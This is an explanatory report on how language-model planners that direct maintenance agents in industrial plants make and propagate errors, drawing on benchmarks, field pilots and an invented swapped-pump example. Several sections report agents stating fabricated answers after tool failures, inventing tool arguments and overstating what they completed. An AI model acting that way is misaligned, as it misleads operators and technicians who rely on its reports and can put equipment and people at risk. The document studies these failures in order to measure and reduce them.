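# Reliability and error propagation when a language-model planner directs agents that act on industrial equipment

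## What does a planner agent direct in a plant, and what can reach the equipment?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting how a passage continues. Since about 2023, engineers have connected such models to other software so that the text can start a database query, a simulation or a command to a machine. Some proposed and experimental maintenance systems use one model, the planner, to direct several agents. The planner, which many papers call an orchestrator or supervisor, receives a goal such as "find out why pump 3 is running hot", divides it into steps and assigns each step to a sub-agent that handles one kind of task. A sub-agent may be a language model, a statistical classifier or a few hundred lines of ordinary code. In *AI Agents and Agentic AI*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2025) list four typical parts of a language-model agent: a profile that fixes its role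 and limits, a memory, a planning module, and an action module that calls outside tools. The tools that the action module can call determine whether a mistake can reach the equipment or only appear on a screen.

Factories had software agents long before language models. *Agent Manufacturing* (2026) compares the classical designs, in which agents coordinate through a predefined protocol, with newer ones that leave coordination to a model's open-ended reasoning while the plant runs. Much of the reliability problem arises because engineers can list in advance every message a predefined protocol allows, but not every plan a language model might produce.

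### A maintenance job from sensor reading to restart

When a bearing in a cooling-water pump begins to wear, a vibration sensor on the casing shows a slow rise above the normal level. A technician or an algorithm compares the pattern with known faults and diagnoses a failing bearing rather than, say, a misaligned shaft. The diagnosis leads to a work order, which specifies the machine, the work it needs, who will do it, the parts and the deadline. A scheduler then finds a time when production can spare the pump.

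An operator then isolates the pump by stopping it, opening its electrical breaker, closing the valves on both sides and releasing the pressure between them. Each technician puts a personal padlock and tag on the breaker and the valves, a practice called lockout/tagout, and someone tries the start button to confirm that the pump won't start. The technicians open the casing and replace the bearing only after this test. To restart the pump, the crew removes the tools and locks, opens the valves in the right order, starts the pump and watches its vibration for a while.

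IIoT World's *Agentic Maintenance*, a trade press article, sorts maintenance software by how much of this work it does. The simplest kind flags a drifting reading. Predictive software estimates when the machine will fail, prescriptive software recommends a repair, and agentic software coordinates the work itself. A planner is agentic software. It might request the vibration history from one sub-agent, a diagnosis from another and a draft work order from a third, then rearrange the schedule if a replacement bearing is out of stock.

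Coordination of that sort is mostly paperwork, but a mistake in isolating or restarting equipment can electrocute or crush someone. Common tests of agent safety barely cover these tasks. Guerin, Dehoux and Nakhla (2026), in *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity*, point out that general risk taxonomies for agents do not cover lockout/tagout, work permits or emergency-shutdown logic.

### The layers between a sentence and a moving part

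A planner produces only text, so it can act only through tool calls, which are structured requests that name a piece of outside software and supply its arguments. Guerin and colleagues describe how this works in a planner that answers questions from control-room staff at a working site of the mining company Eramet. The model writes each request in a fixed format. A routing program, written in ordinary code, translates the request and runs the software, which returns a structured result that the model reads before it continues. Other code checks the format and the agent's permissions, limits the rate of calls and keeps a log. The design also specifies health-and-safety rules at this stage, but the prototype does not yet enforce them.

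When a tool belongs to a machine, the call goes to the machine's controller. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026) gives an example from a simulation of a physical factory. Each of the six factory modules has a language-model agent and a tool server that lists what the module can do. When the agent calls one of these skills, the server forwards the request through OPC UA, a standard for exchanging data and commands between industrial machines.

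That connection leads to the programmable logic controller (PLC), the industrial computer that runs a machine's fixed control program. Typically many times a second, it reads the sensors, runs the program and sets the motors and valves, and it does not need a language model to do this. The control program usually contains interlocks, which are fixed rules that block an action unless stated conditions hold. For example, a pump's interlock may block a start command while the suction valve is closed. Many hazardous processes also have a safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors, logic and actuators that brings the process to a safe state when a measurement passes a limit. If the pressure in a vessel gets too high, this system cuts the feed regardless of any command from the PLC, the operator or the planner.

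The planner is too slow for the fastest of these layers. Guerin and colleagues leave millisecond control to the PLCs and the plant's supervisory software. The four sample queries for which they give timings took between 70 and 130 seconds each, which is far too slow for a loop that must correct a valve twice a second. The planner can therefore at most give a controller a target or tell it when to start and stop, and the controller makes the corrections.

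The plant's existing safety layers do not make the planner harmless. An interlock checks the state of the plant and has no access to the reason for a command. Suppose a planner confuses two pumps and stops pump 4, which is healthy, instead of pump 3. The command is well formed, pump 4 is in a state that permits stopping, and no pressure or temperature has passed a limit, so every layer lets the command through. Interlocks and safety instrumented systems catch conditions that engineers foresaw as dangerous, but they can miss a command that is wrong only for a particular machine at a particular time.

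Not every route to the equipment passes through every layer. *Agentic AI-enabled Semantic Commissioning of a Cognitive Digital Twin for Reconfigurable Manufacturing* (2026) describes agents that can now interact with PLCs through industrial interfaces without hand-written scripts, though it notes that current practice favours keeping a person in the loop. An agent that controls the mouse on an operator's screen enters at the operator's level, with the operator's rights. A robot that switches a breaker with its gripper bypasses the control software, leaving only the switchgear's mechanical protection.

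### Five degrees of access

What an error can do depends on what the sub-agents' tools can write to. Five degrees are worth distinguishing:

1. Reading data: the agent queries sensors, logs, manuals and maintenance records.
2. Recommending: the agent proposes a diagnosis or an action to a person, who carries it out or does not.
3. Writing work orders: the agent creates or changes records in the maintenance system, and people and stores act on them.
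4. Changing setpoints: the agent alters the target value that a controller tries to hold, such as 21 °C in an office or 6 bar in a pipe.
5. Direct actuation: the agent starts, stops or moves something, be it a motor, a valve, a breaker or a robot arm.

(Actuation in the wide sense covers any command that changes the physical state of equipment, and so takes in setpoints too.)

An agent's access to equipment is separate from its permission to act on it. The Eramet system has three permission settings: the agent suggests actions, acts after a person approves, or acts alone within a list of reversible actions that people have authorised beforehand. An agent whose tool opens valves has access to them under all three settings, including when an operator approves an action without checking it.

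If an agent can only read plant data, an error ends as a false statement, which does harm only if somebody relies on it. The same is true of a recommendation, but a recommendation is more persuasive because it comes with reasons, and those reasons may be bad even when the answer is good. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, a review of language models in heating, ventilation and air conditioning by Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026), cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues on air-handling units. Additional training raised a model's accuracy at naming faults from 29.5% to nearly 100%, but its causal reasoning could still be wrong. A technician who applies a wrong explanation to another machine, where the same symptom has a different cause, will be misled.

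Errors in work orders can have physical consequences because technicians act on them. An order that names the wrong pump may send a technician to open a machine in service, and one that omits a valve from the isolation list leaves pressure behind a flange that someone is about to unbolt. Errors also persist in the records. If an agent closes an order for a bearing that nobody replaced, the next diagnosis will be based on the false premise that the bearing is new.

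Changing setpoints is the first degree of access at which equipment responds without a person in between. The controller follows a setpoint even when it is wrong. In an office, the result is a cold room and a larger energy bill. In a chemical process, a wrong setpoint well inside the permitted range can still spoil a batch or wear out a compressor, and the safety instrumented system will not act because no limit has been reached. The harm usually builds over minutes or hours, which leaves time to notice it. Direct actuation often removes that time, and some actions cannot be undone. If an agent opens a drain valve, for example, closing it again does not recover what has already drained out.

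The list is ordered from indirect to direct action on the equipment, which only roughly matches the order of danger. An incomplete isolation list acts indirectly but can kill someone, whereas changing a thermostat directly by half a degree cannot.

### Three designs

In 2026, Mojtaba Farahani, Thor Wuest and their co-author Khan published a framework for prescriptive maintenance, which proposes a repair as well as predicting when a failure will occur. The framework recommends maintenance but does not carry it out. A language-model planner manages the workflow, keeps track of context and directs specialised agents. These agents work out what the columns of a dataset mean, prepare the data, choose a statistical model and turn its output into a ranked list of maintenance actions. Small language models and rule-based programs do the narrow jobs close to the machines, where a large model would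 be slow and expensive. In *AI that assists, not replaces*, an article from the University of South Carolina's Molinaroli College of Engineering and Computing, Wuest and Farahani describe an expert who checks the results at each step and approves any action, and Wuest says the system "never takes control". The proof of concept ran on two industrial datasets, so no recommendation reached a machine. Wuest and Farahani are now trying to run the framework on a physical system with live data.

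The second design reaches a machine through its screen. *LLM-based multi-agent system for autonomous maintenance process of machine tools*, a Prognostics and Health Management Society paper by Park, Cho and colleagues, describes a supervisor with three sub-agents. A chatbot asks the user what is wrong and writes down a goal, such as clearing a numbered alarm. A solution finder searches the machine's manual for the procedure and converts it into single operations, each with a precondition, a button or text box to act on, and an expected outcome. An actor then performs the operations on the operator panel of a computer-controlled machine tool. It sends a screenshot to a model that can read images, gets the button's coordinates, and moves the mouse there and clicks. The planner's work is split between the supervisor, which only decides which agent runs next, and the solution finder, which writes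 the steps.

Park and colleagues tested the system on one alarm, and they had invented both the alarm and its manual page. The alarm meant that no machining program was registered, and the fix was to register one. They report that the system cleared the alarm. They also report correct step sequences in 76.6% of cases and correct screen coordinates in 23.3%, which would fit 23 and 7 successes in 30 runs. The second figure is hard to reconcile with their description of the system as reliable. Wrong coordinates matter more because the system acts through a mouse pointer. A tool server like the one in the simulated six-module factory offers a list of named skills and rejects any other call, whereas a mouse pointer can land on anything the screen displays. If the panel also changes parameters or operating modes, a misplaced click may be a valid command that nobody planned. Registering a program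 is about as harmless as any task on a machine tool, so the test shows little about such cases. Park and colleagues list safeguards that intercept unsafe operations as future work.

Robots give the third design its access. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchical LLM-Based Framework for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Orchestration*, use a language model on a local computer to direct a two-armed robot that works on electrical panels, a wheeled vehicle that patrols and transports, and a single arm that fetches tools from drawers. The planner works from a structured description of the facility, which lists the rooms and their contents, the connections between them, and the abilities that each kind of work demands. From a command such as "Turn off the switch of switchgear in Room 4" it derives a sequence of tasks, and each task takes the form of a triplet:

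task = ⟨robot, skill, target object⟩

The planner can assign a task t to a robot a only if the robot has every skill the task requires (S(a) ⊇ Req(t)). A job that needs two coordinated arms therefore cannot go to the tool-fetching arm. Once the planner has assigned the task, separate controllers carry out the movement without its involvement.

Safety rules prohibit robot trials like theirs in working power plants, so Lee and colleagues built a mock-up with a full-size distribution panel on one floor of a building. The best planner they tried produced a correct plan for 91.7% of 60 written commands. In separate trials, 20 for each task, the two-armed robot opened the panel door every time, measured a voltage in 90% of attempts and turned off a switch in 80%. Multiplying these rates would not give a success rate for whole jobs, because the planning test left out physical execution.

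Some of the safeguards in this system work independently of the planner. The vehicle makes an emergency stop when its laser scanner detects an obstacle within a minimum distance, and the two-armed robot operates under fixed torque limits and inside a workspace that its designers verified beforehand. A torque limit prevents the arm from tearing a switch out of the panel, but the arm can still turn off the wrong switch, which in a power plant may feed the cooling pumps. The paper's conclusion that these safeguards keep planning errors from compromising the facility's physical safety is therefore too strong. The paper itself acknowledges that if the facility description is false, for instance because a tool is missing from its drawer, the planner will produce a logically valid plan that fails in execution.

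### How far deployment has gone

None of the three designs has run in routine production. The broader surveys suggest this is typical. In *Industrial Agentic AI*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) judge that industrial applications are still at an early stage and often follow predefined workflows, and that existing methods remain limited in process control.

The most careful count comes from heating and ventilation, where the hazards are milder than in a refinery and autonomy might be expected sooner. Neubauer and colleagues sorted 66 peer-reviewed studies published between 2023 and March 2026 by who holds responsibility: the model advises and a person decides; a person reviews what the model produces; the model acts alone where little is at stake; or the model acts alone where safety is at stake, as in an emergency boiler shutdown. No study fell into the last group. Four had a model acting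 alone at low risk, all in comfort or advisory settings. Only four papers, describing three field trials, reached a pilot in a real building, and none reported sustained operation. The reviewers classed no study as ready for adoption, three as near-term and 63 as research only.

One of the pilots, Office-in-the-Loop, did let a model change setpoints. Sawada and colleagues gave the model overhead heat maps of a real office, sensor data and the occupants' comments, and it issued temperature setpoints over two periods totalling about seven and a half weeks. They report energy savings of 47.9%. The reviewers count this as a system with people in the loop, because the occupants' feedback served as a safeguard. Of the 15 studies of control, it is the only one with evidence from a real building, and 12 of the others ran purely in simulation. A paper on a hospital's chillers presents its work as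 a field study, but its methods section describes a simulation calibrated to the plant.

The empty category shows that, by March 2026, no researchers had reported in indexed journals or conferences that they had given a language model unsupervised control of safety-critical building equipment. Someone may still have done so without appearing in the review, which excluded preprints and vendor demonstrations. Neubauer and colleagues acknowledge that this may omit both the most advanced systems and the failed ones. One person did all the coding. The review also cannot be used to estimate an accident rate, since a company whose agent damaged a chiller would have little reason to report it in a journal.

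Of the company projects considered here that fall outside the review's scope, the Eramet system is the best documented. It ran at the site for twelve weeks between April and June 2026 and handled, by its authors' estimate, several dozen queries from a small number of users. Its agents read production history and rainfall data and explain, for example, why output fell in a given week. Two of the three authors work for Eramet, but they acknowledge that they report no controlled evaluation and that, until the health-and-safety rules are active, the escalation of risky actions to a person depends on the permission settings alone.

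## What mistakes does the planner make before anything moves?

A planner can go wrong while it is still reading data and writing down steps. Suppose an engineer asks it which of eight cooling-water pumps most needs a new bearing, and tells it to draft the repair job. Six kinds of mistake can spoil the result:

1. An invented action or argument: the planner requests an oil analysis from a pump that has no sampling point, much as a robot planner may call for a movement that the robot cannot make.
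2. An incomplete search: it reads the vibration of five pumps and names the worst of the five.
3. A value attached to the wrong machine: it reads all eight pumps but credits pump 3's vibration to pump 4.
4. A misapplied rule: the engineer wanted the pump furthest above its own normal level, and the planner picks the one with the highest reading.
5. A wrong order of steps: the draft has a technician open the casing before anyone releases the pressure. In a process plant, the same mistake might start a pump before its suction valve opens.
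6. An answer given after a tool has failed: the vibration database does not respond, and the planner names a pump anyway.

The format checks between the planner and its tools can catch some invented calls, such as a request to a tool that does not exist. They usually do not catch the planner's other mistakes, such as a well-formed command for the wrong pump.

### Wrong answers from a working classifier

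When an agent gives a wrong answer, the fault may lie in the agent or in the tools it consulted. *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents* (Ajenifujah, Dong and colleagues, University of Michigan and General Motors, November 2026) reports an experiment designed so that only the agent could be at fault.

They study ultrasonic metal welding, which joins thin metal parts such as battery tabs. A tool called a horn presses the parts together and vibrates about 20,000 times a second until they bond. The horn wears, and workers can't easily see the wear on the factory floor, so the team already had software that infers it. Four sensors record each weld, and a fixed classifier uses the signals to label the tool new, worn or damaged, with a probability for each label. Another classifier labels the metal surface clean, polished or contaminated.

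The agents could reach these classifiers only through tool calls. All six models answered every question about a single weld correctly. The harder tasks concerned a batch. Five of them used the same eight welds:

- Which weld has the highest probability of a worn tool?
- Which has the highest confidence in its surface label?
- Which has the largest signal from the displacement sensor?
- Which is the first on the list whose tool is not new?
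- How many have a tool label with a confidence below 0.99?

In the sixth task, agents compared two welds and identified which sensor differed most between them. Ajenifujah and colleagues made the answer key by applying each rule directly to the classifiers' outputs, and they accepted only exact matches. Because the key contains any errors the classifiers made, those errors cannot count against an agent, and an answer marked correct may still be wrong about the weld. On conditions held back from training, the tool classifier was right 92.2% of the time and the surface classifier only 56.8%.

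The team ran the six tasks three times with each model in July 2026. They also rewrote three of the tasks in nine ways each, from a bare instruction to a long story with a distracting detail.

| Model | Original tasks correct (of 18) | Reworded tasks correct (of 81) | Cost per reworded task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 80 | $0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 | 80 | $0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18 | 72 | $0.32 |
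| o4-mini | 17 | 69 | $0.05 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 12 | 58 | $0.02 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7 | 44 | $0.05 |

Scores on the original tasks range from 39% to 100%. Longer wording did not steadily lower accuracy, and higher-priced models were not reliably more accurate. Opus, the most expensive model, made all nine of its errors on the task of finding the most worn tool. In that task, five of the eight welds had a probability of almost exactly 1, and the answer depended on differences of a few billionths. No maintenance decision would depend on such a small difference, so these nine errors are weak evidence of how Opus would perform in a plant.

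To find out how the agents failed, Ajenifujah and colleagues reran the four tasks where most errors had occurred and logged every value that a tool returned. Of 72 attempts, 15 failed, 13 of them by the two GPT-4.1 models. In 10 failures the agent never obtained the value that decided the answer (incomplete coverage), and in 4 it had the value but applied the rule wrongly (aggregation). In the remaining failure, o4-mini misused the tool that summarises a weld's sensors. The tool takes no arguments, but o4-mini supplied invented sensor values in seven of its eight calls, and the software rejected all seven with an error message. The model then had a genuine summary of only one weld out of eight, but still named a winner. In the reworded tests, o4-mini made 87 calls with invented values. This habit can't be seen in its score of 17 out of 18 on the original tasks, only in the trace, which logs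 every call, its arguments and the value returned.

### Eight loads in a row

Nine of the 15 failures ended with the agent naming the first weld on the list. All nine came from the GPT-4.1 models and were related to how the tools store data.

An agent must load a weld before it can query it. The loading tool puts one weld's data into working memory and replaces whatever was there. The reading tools take no weld number and report on whichever weld is in memory, so the agent has to keep track of which one that is. In a correct run, the agent loads and classifies each weld before loading the next.

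Model providers often let a model send several tool calls in one turn, called parallel tool calls. In all nine failures, the agent issued eight load calls before it read anything. Each load overwrote the previous one, so only the eighth weld was in memory when the readings began. When asked for the first weld whose tool was not new, gpt-4.1 classified the eighth weld and then answered 12798, the number of the first weld on the list. The correct answer was 12891. It made the same mistake in all three runs, each time after using only 9 of its 60 allowed tool calls.

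In October 2026 the team switched off parallel tool calls, so gpt-4.1 had to wait for the result of each call before sending the next. It got 60 out of 60 attempts right, compared with 25 out of 60 under the default setting. The model, questions and classifiers had not changed. Evidently gpt-4.1 could apply the rules to eight welds if it read each one before loading the next.

This follow-up covers one model. Ajenifujah and colleagues are still testing a more thorough remedy, requiring the agent to name the weld in every call. Their tools only read data, so the worst outcome was a wrong number. If a plant's interface had a stop command that acted on whichever pump the agent selected last, the same mistake would stop the wrong pump.

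A short script answers all six tasks exactly, and the team used one to produce the answer key. If a maintenance crew asks the same question every morning, a script is the better choice because it costs almost nothing to run and never skips a weld. A language model is worth using when people phrase requests in ways that nobody has programmed for. Even then, it could turn the request into a call to a tested function, such as "most worn weld in this list", and let code loop over the welds.

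### Planning first or deciding step by step

The welding tasks need one set of classifiers and a simple rule, whereas *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of maintenance work. The benchmark, built mostly by researchers at IBM, has 141 questions about real equipment in a data centre, mainly four chillers and two air-handling units. The data include 2.3 million sensor readings and about 4,200 work orders from 11 years. Four sub-agents fetch sensor data, match failure modes to sensors, make forecasts and handle work orders. Ninety-nine of the questions need one sub-agent, and the other 42 need several.

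One question is about the predicted energy use of chiller 9 in the week of 27 April 2020. The correct response is that it can't be predicted, because the chiller's power reading was zero from 20 to 25 April and the machine was evidently off. A planner that requests the forecast anyway has made a mistake, even though the call is valid, the tool is the right one, and it may return a number.

Patel and colleagues compared two ways of directing the sub-agents. In the step-by-step design, the planner calls a sub-agent and reads the result before choosing the next call. In the plan-first design, the planner writes out all the steps and their dependencies, a reviewer checks them, and another component carries them out. A language model, which had been compared with four human experts on 40 tasks, graded the answers. With gpt-4.1 as the planner, the system completed 65% of tasks in the step-by-step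 design and 38% in the plan-first design. The best plan-first score for any model was 46%, and no model exceeded 70% in either design.

The Chiller 9 example suggests why, since a planner that must commit to every step at the start does not yet know that the machine was off. But the comparison tests only one plan-first design, and design details affect the results. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) brings together fourteen unpublished reports on follow-up projects, several by students at Columbia University. In one, on electrical transformers, changing only the planning method raised the pass rate from 43.2% to 55.5%. The variants included plan-first with added verification and a design in which the model generates questions for itself. Planning first also lets a person or a simulator inspect the whole plan before any of it runs, an advantage that a completion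 score does not measure.

AssetOpsBench then used a language model to label the failures in 881 step-by-step traces. Besides the types already known from other research, it found 160 cases of poor recovery from an error and 122 in which the agent overstated what it had completed. Agents also failed to ask for clarification about 10% of the time. When sub-agents could ask the planner questions, completion with llama-4-maverick rose from 59% to 66%. Evidently, some of the planner's instructions had been too vague to act on, and the sub-agents had carried on anyway.

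Work orders were the hardest subject for the smaller models. Llama-3-70B completed 18 of 22 questions on failure modes but only 7 of 36 on work orders. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness in a public competition on the benchmark. In the planning track, every team used Llama-3-70B with the same sub-agents and could change only the planning prompt and the code around it. No team scored above 72.73% on the public scenarios, which is 8 of 11. One entry at that score was practically the starter template, while another had a prompt about twelve times as long. The average over 20 teams fell from 54.0% on the public scenarios to 42.7% on 11 hidden scenarios about other kinds of equipment. Each scenario is worth about nine percentage points, so the ranking of individual teams means little.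 The work-order result is firmer, because the three hardest scenarios in both sets were work-order tasks, and agents invented content in more than 73% of attempts at them.

### Better data for the same model

AssetOpsBench keeps its data in separate documents and tables. To count one chiller's events in 2019, an agent has to search many records, read the dates and add up the matches. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026) moves the same data into a knowledge graph, a database that stores machines, sensors and failures as points and the relations between them as labelled links. The language model then only has to write a database query and put the result into words, because the database does the counting.

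GPT-4 passed 82% of 139 scenarios with the graph, compared with a published 65% with the original files. Two later OpenAI models, GPT-4o and gpt-4.1, reached 83%. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru also wrote fixed handlers that match each type of question to a query without using a language model. These handlers passed 99%.

The gain from the graph is probably smaller than 17 points, because the 65% and the 82% come from different scoring methods. When the two researchers regraded their runs with IBM's rubric, but with a different model as judge, gpt-4.1 scored 0.71 for task completion against IBM's 0.65. Its score for retrieving the right data fell from 0.77 to 0.51, since a database query cannot produce a forecast. The researchers knew the benchmark's questions when they wrote the handlers that scored 99%, and 53 of the 139 answers came from handlers that never used the graph. Their company develops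 the graph database, and they did not test an ordinary relational database with equally careful prompts.

The failed first attempt may be more useful to an engineer than the final score. With the first version of the prompt, the graph system passed only 55% of scenarios, fewer than the published result with the original files. The prompt gave the wrong names for the database fields, so the model queried fields that did not exist, and it passed 30% of the questions on failure modes. Correcting the names raised that to 93%. Engineers call this kind of information grounding, meaning the facts about the actual plant that the planner receives along with its task, such as equipment lists and permitted states. If those facts are wrong, the model can reason well and still get the wrong answer.

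### What stronger models still get wrong

*PHMForge* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer set of 99 maintenance scenarios covering eight classes of equipment, including bearings, motors, aircraft engines and battery cells. The agents use 39 tools that run published diagnostic algorithms. The best combination of model and agent software solved 80.8% of the scenarios.

Li and colleagues sort the failures by what went wrong in the trace. A reasoning error is an incoherent plan or the choice of an unsuitable tool. A tool-invocation error is a malformed call. An orchestration error is a set of valid calls in the wrong order, or a run that stops too early. Malformed calls came mostly from small open-weight models and were rare in the strongest models, while orchestration errors were the most common failure across models. Li and colleagues write that the leading models are "stronger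 at calling tools than at planning when to call them." Format checks are therefore less useful with better models, which rarely make the mistakes that those checks catch.

The 80.8% also depends on favourable conditions. When the agents had to find the right dataset, the score fell by 21.3 percentage points. In their review of the follow-up projects, Patel and colleagues report that vague questions of the kind an operator might ask cut the success rate on the same benchmark from 80.6% to 48.6%, and that the rate was 84.1% for bearings but 42.7% for motors. Li and colleagues also revised or dropped any scenario that their tools could not solve, so the benchmark does not measure how often a planner detects that it has no suitable tool, a situation that must arise regularly in a real plant.

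Other projects in that review looked at single types of error:

- Needless calls: 35.5% of the traces in one project called an expensive forecasting tool for no good reason, nearly always on questions outside its subject. A rule that skipped the tool when another sub-agent was confident enough raised the share of runs with the right agents in the right order from 6.5% to 88.9%. Fully correct answers rose only from 13.0% to 30.4%.
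- Confusion between machines: another project saved time by reusing stored answers to similar questions. A quarter of the matches were wrong, because two questions with almost the same wording can concern different machines.
- More reasoning: letting a Gemma planner reason at length before it answered cut invented content from 12% to 5% of cases. It made no difference to whether the planner fetched the right data or called the agents in the right order.

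These maintenance tests do not include the newest models. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and Anthropic has since replaced Opus 4.7, the most expensive model in the welding study. The closest recent evidence comes from office software. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, published results from a test in which agents work on business systems through 512 tools. Many of the actions are irreversible, so an agent cannot keep trying until something works, and the grading counts unintended side effects as well as whether the agent reached the goal. Claude Fable 5 came first with 51%, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash with 50%. These scores do not carry over to industrial equipment, but they give no reason to assume that newer models have solved the problem of long jobs with irreversible steps.

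### Answers given after a tool has failed

The tools worked in most of these tests, but in plants, sensors drop out, databases lock and network connections fail. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (November 2026), Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford deliberately caused tool failures while four models worked on 30 non-industrial tasks involving files, databases and web requests. In each run, one tool call failed in one of nine ways, such as a timeout, a denied permission or a result with missing data. Every task could still be solved another way, and the researchers knew the right answer in advance.

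Each of the 2,100 runs ended in one of three ways: the agent reached the correct answer despite the fault, failed honestly by reporting that it had no result, or fabricated by stating a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest rate of correct recovery (19% of runs) and the highest rate of fabrication (26%), while DeepSeek-V4 had the highest recovery rate (68%) and the lowest fabrication rate (6%). Models that recovered often were not always honest about failure. Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered in 63% of runs, nearly as often as DeepSeek-V4, but fabricated in 19%, more than three times as often.

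The type of fault made more difference than the model. When a tool refused permission, agents recovered in only 7% of runs, but they reported the problem honestly in 78% and fabricated in 15%. When a tool returned part of the data as though it were complete, they fabricated in 38%. In one example, an agent added up half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. The 38% is probably an underestimate, because the fault left the data unchanged in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred.

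Partial data are harder to notice than a refused request, because the planner gets no sign that anything is missing. Suppose a planner asks for a day of bearing temperatures and gets only the readings up to noon. It can correctly compute a maximum of 61 °C and report that the bearing is healthy, although the temperature reached 90 °C at three in the afternoon. The technician has no reason to doubt the number either, whereas a refused request would have led someone to investigate.

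Kaynar and colleagues use the term "silent ingestion" for an agent accepting faulty data at first sight and building on them. They report that agents which retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in only 7% of runs, against 21% for those that retried once or not at all. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because partial data never produce a visible failure, so runs with partial data tend to fall in the low-retry group. Their controlled experiment is better evidence, because it made the same call fail at the same point in the same tasks and changed only what the call returned. Agents fabricated in 35% of runs after misleading partial data, 20% after an empty result and 16% after a plain refusal. The gap appeared in all four models, though for the smallest it was only 37% against 33%.

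An instruction never to make up a value lowered fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but it had no effect in the most dangerous case, partial data, because an agent that has not detected the gap does not detect that it is inventing a value. Removing the model's written reasoning raised fabrication to 25.6% and left correct recovery unchanged. This fits the result with the Gemma planner, where reasoning reduced invention but did not improve the plan.

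A monitor that combined a stronger language model with ordinary code raised correct recovery from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. The model stepped in after errors, while the code recalculated totals and checked whether the figures in the final answer appeared in the tools' outputs. For partial data, however, fabrication fell only from 38% to 32%. The monitor checked for problems after an error message, and truncated data don't produce one, so it never acted in 224 of 324 such runs. Recalculating the total did not help either, because the agent had added up the available rows correctly. Knowing how much data to expect would help. If a sensor records once a minute, fixed code can check that a full day contains 1,440 readings before the planner sees any of them.

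## How does a planner's mistake pass to the agents below it, and how fast do errors add up?

If the planner writes the wrong pump number into its plan, every sub-agent that needs a pump number receives the wrong one. Fixed code can detect missing sensor readings by counting them, but it has no comparable test for a complete set of readings filed under the wrong pump.

### Two pumps with swapped tags

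The following case is invented. Pump 3 supplies cooling water to a process and has a worn bearing. Pump 4, its standby, is healthy and starts automatically if pump 3 stops. The planner fetches a month of vibration data for both pumps and correctly picks out the one that is getting worse, but it swaps the two equipment tags when it writes its plan. The plan now describes pump 4 as the failing machine and pump 3 as the healthy one. Three sub-agents receive a task each:

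1. Diagnosis: the planner sends the rising vibration data under the heading "pump 4" and asks what is wrong. The diagnosis agent recognises the pattern of a damaged bearing, which is correct, and reports a damaged bearing in pump 4.
2. Scheduling: the scheduling agent looks for six hours in which the plant can spare pump 4. That is easy, because pump 3 is carrying the load. The stores have the right bearing, and since the two pumps are identical, the part number gives nothing away.
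3. Isolation: the isolation agent looks up the correct breaker and valves for pump 4, disables its automatic start, opens the breaker and closes the motor-driven valves. An interlock blocks this sequence unless the other pump is running. Pump 3 is running, so the interlock allows it.

All three sub-agents followed the planner's instructions exactly. The plant has lost its healthy pump and depends on the one with the failing bearing. If that bearing seizes before anyone notices, cooling stops because no standby is left.

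Meanwhile the planner has received three reports of success, each repeating the tag the planner supplied. If it counts them as evidence, its summary will say that the diagnosis "confirmed" a fault in pump 4 and that the isolation went to plan, so an operator who reads the summary will see three agents in agreement.

A small change to the first task would have exposed the mistake. Had the diagnosis agent fetched pump 4's vibration itself, instead of accepting the data that came with the order, it would have found a flat line and reported no fault. A great deal therefore depends on which facts a sub-agent looks up and which it takes from the planner. (The pattern also occurs outside invented examples: in one plant experiment, a correct action agent executed a wrong plan.)

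### How a handoff lets the error through

None of the three sub-agents in the example had enough information to recognize the planner's mistake. The scheduling agent never received the vibration data, and the isolation agent received only a pump number and an instruction. A planner usually tells each sub-agent only what its own task requires. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a poor division of the work therefore affects every agent downstream.

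More context might not have helped, because language models tend to build on whatever another agent sends them. Reid and colleagues note that a human colleague might question an odd result first. They imagine a factory where a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as 105K. The purchasing agent orders material for 105,000 units at rush prices, the production agent books overtime, and the logistics agent reserves a fleet of trucks. Most human buyers would have checked with someone about a tenfold jump in demand. Swapped equipment tags are harder to catch, because "pump 4" is as plausible as "pump 3".

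Two agents can also understand the same word differently when neither has made a mistake. In another of their imagined cases, an agent that manages a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning that it will not collapse but cannot yet carry a full load. An agent that writes public announcements takes the word to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use power normally, and the surge causes a second blackout. Many maintenance terms are ambiguous in the same way. For example, a pump that is "out of service" may be only stopped, or stopped and locked out, and a technician who confuses the two could be killed.

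These are illustrations, and they give no idea of how common each problem is. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to find out by having annotators go through 824 execution logs from multi-agent systems and classify the errors in messages from one agent to another:

- Signal corruption (36.8%): the message contains a wrong value or a malformed result, and the receiver treats it as fact.
- Data gap (29.1%): the message omits something the receiver needs, such as a unit, a condition or a limit.
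- Referential drift (27.3%): the two agents use one name for different things, or different names for the same thing.
- Capability gap (6.8%): the task goes to an agent that is unsuited to it.

The swapped pump tags are closest to referential drift, though they are arguably signal corruption. The percentages are shares of the errors found and don't measure how many messages arrived intact.

Lin and colleagues then trained a small model, AgentAsk, to decide at each handoff whether to ask a question before the work continues. It raised accuracy by up to 4.69% on five benchmarks and added less than 10% to time and cost. A question helps most when the sender has left something out. When the sender is wrong, a question helps only if it goes to a different source. A planner that has mistakenly chosen pump 4 will answer "pump 4" when asked which pump it means. Checking the equipment register won't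 help either, since both pumps exist, and only the vibration sensor on pump 4 can show that the plan is wrong.

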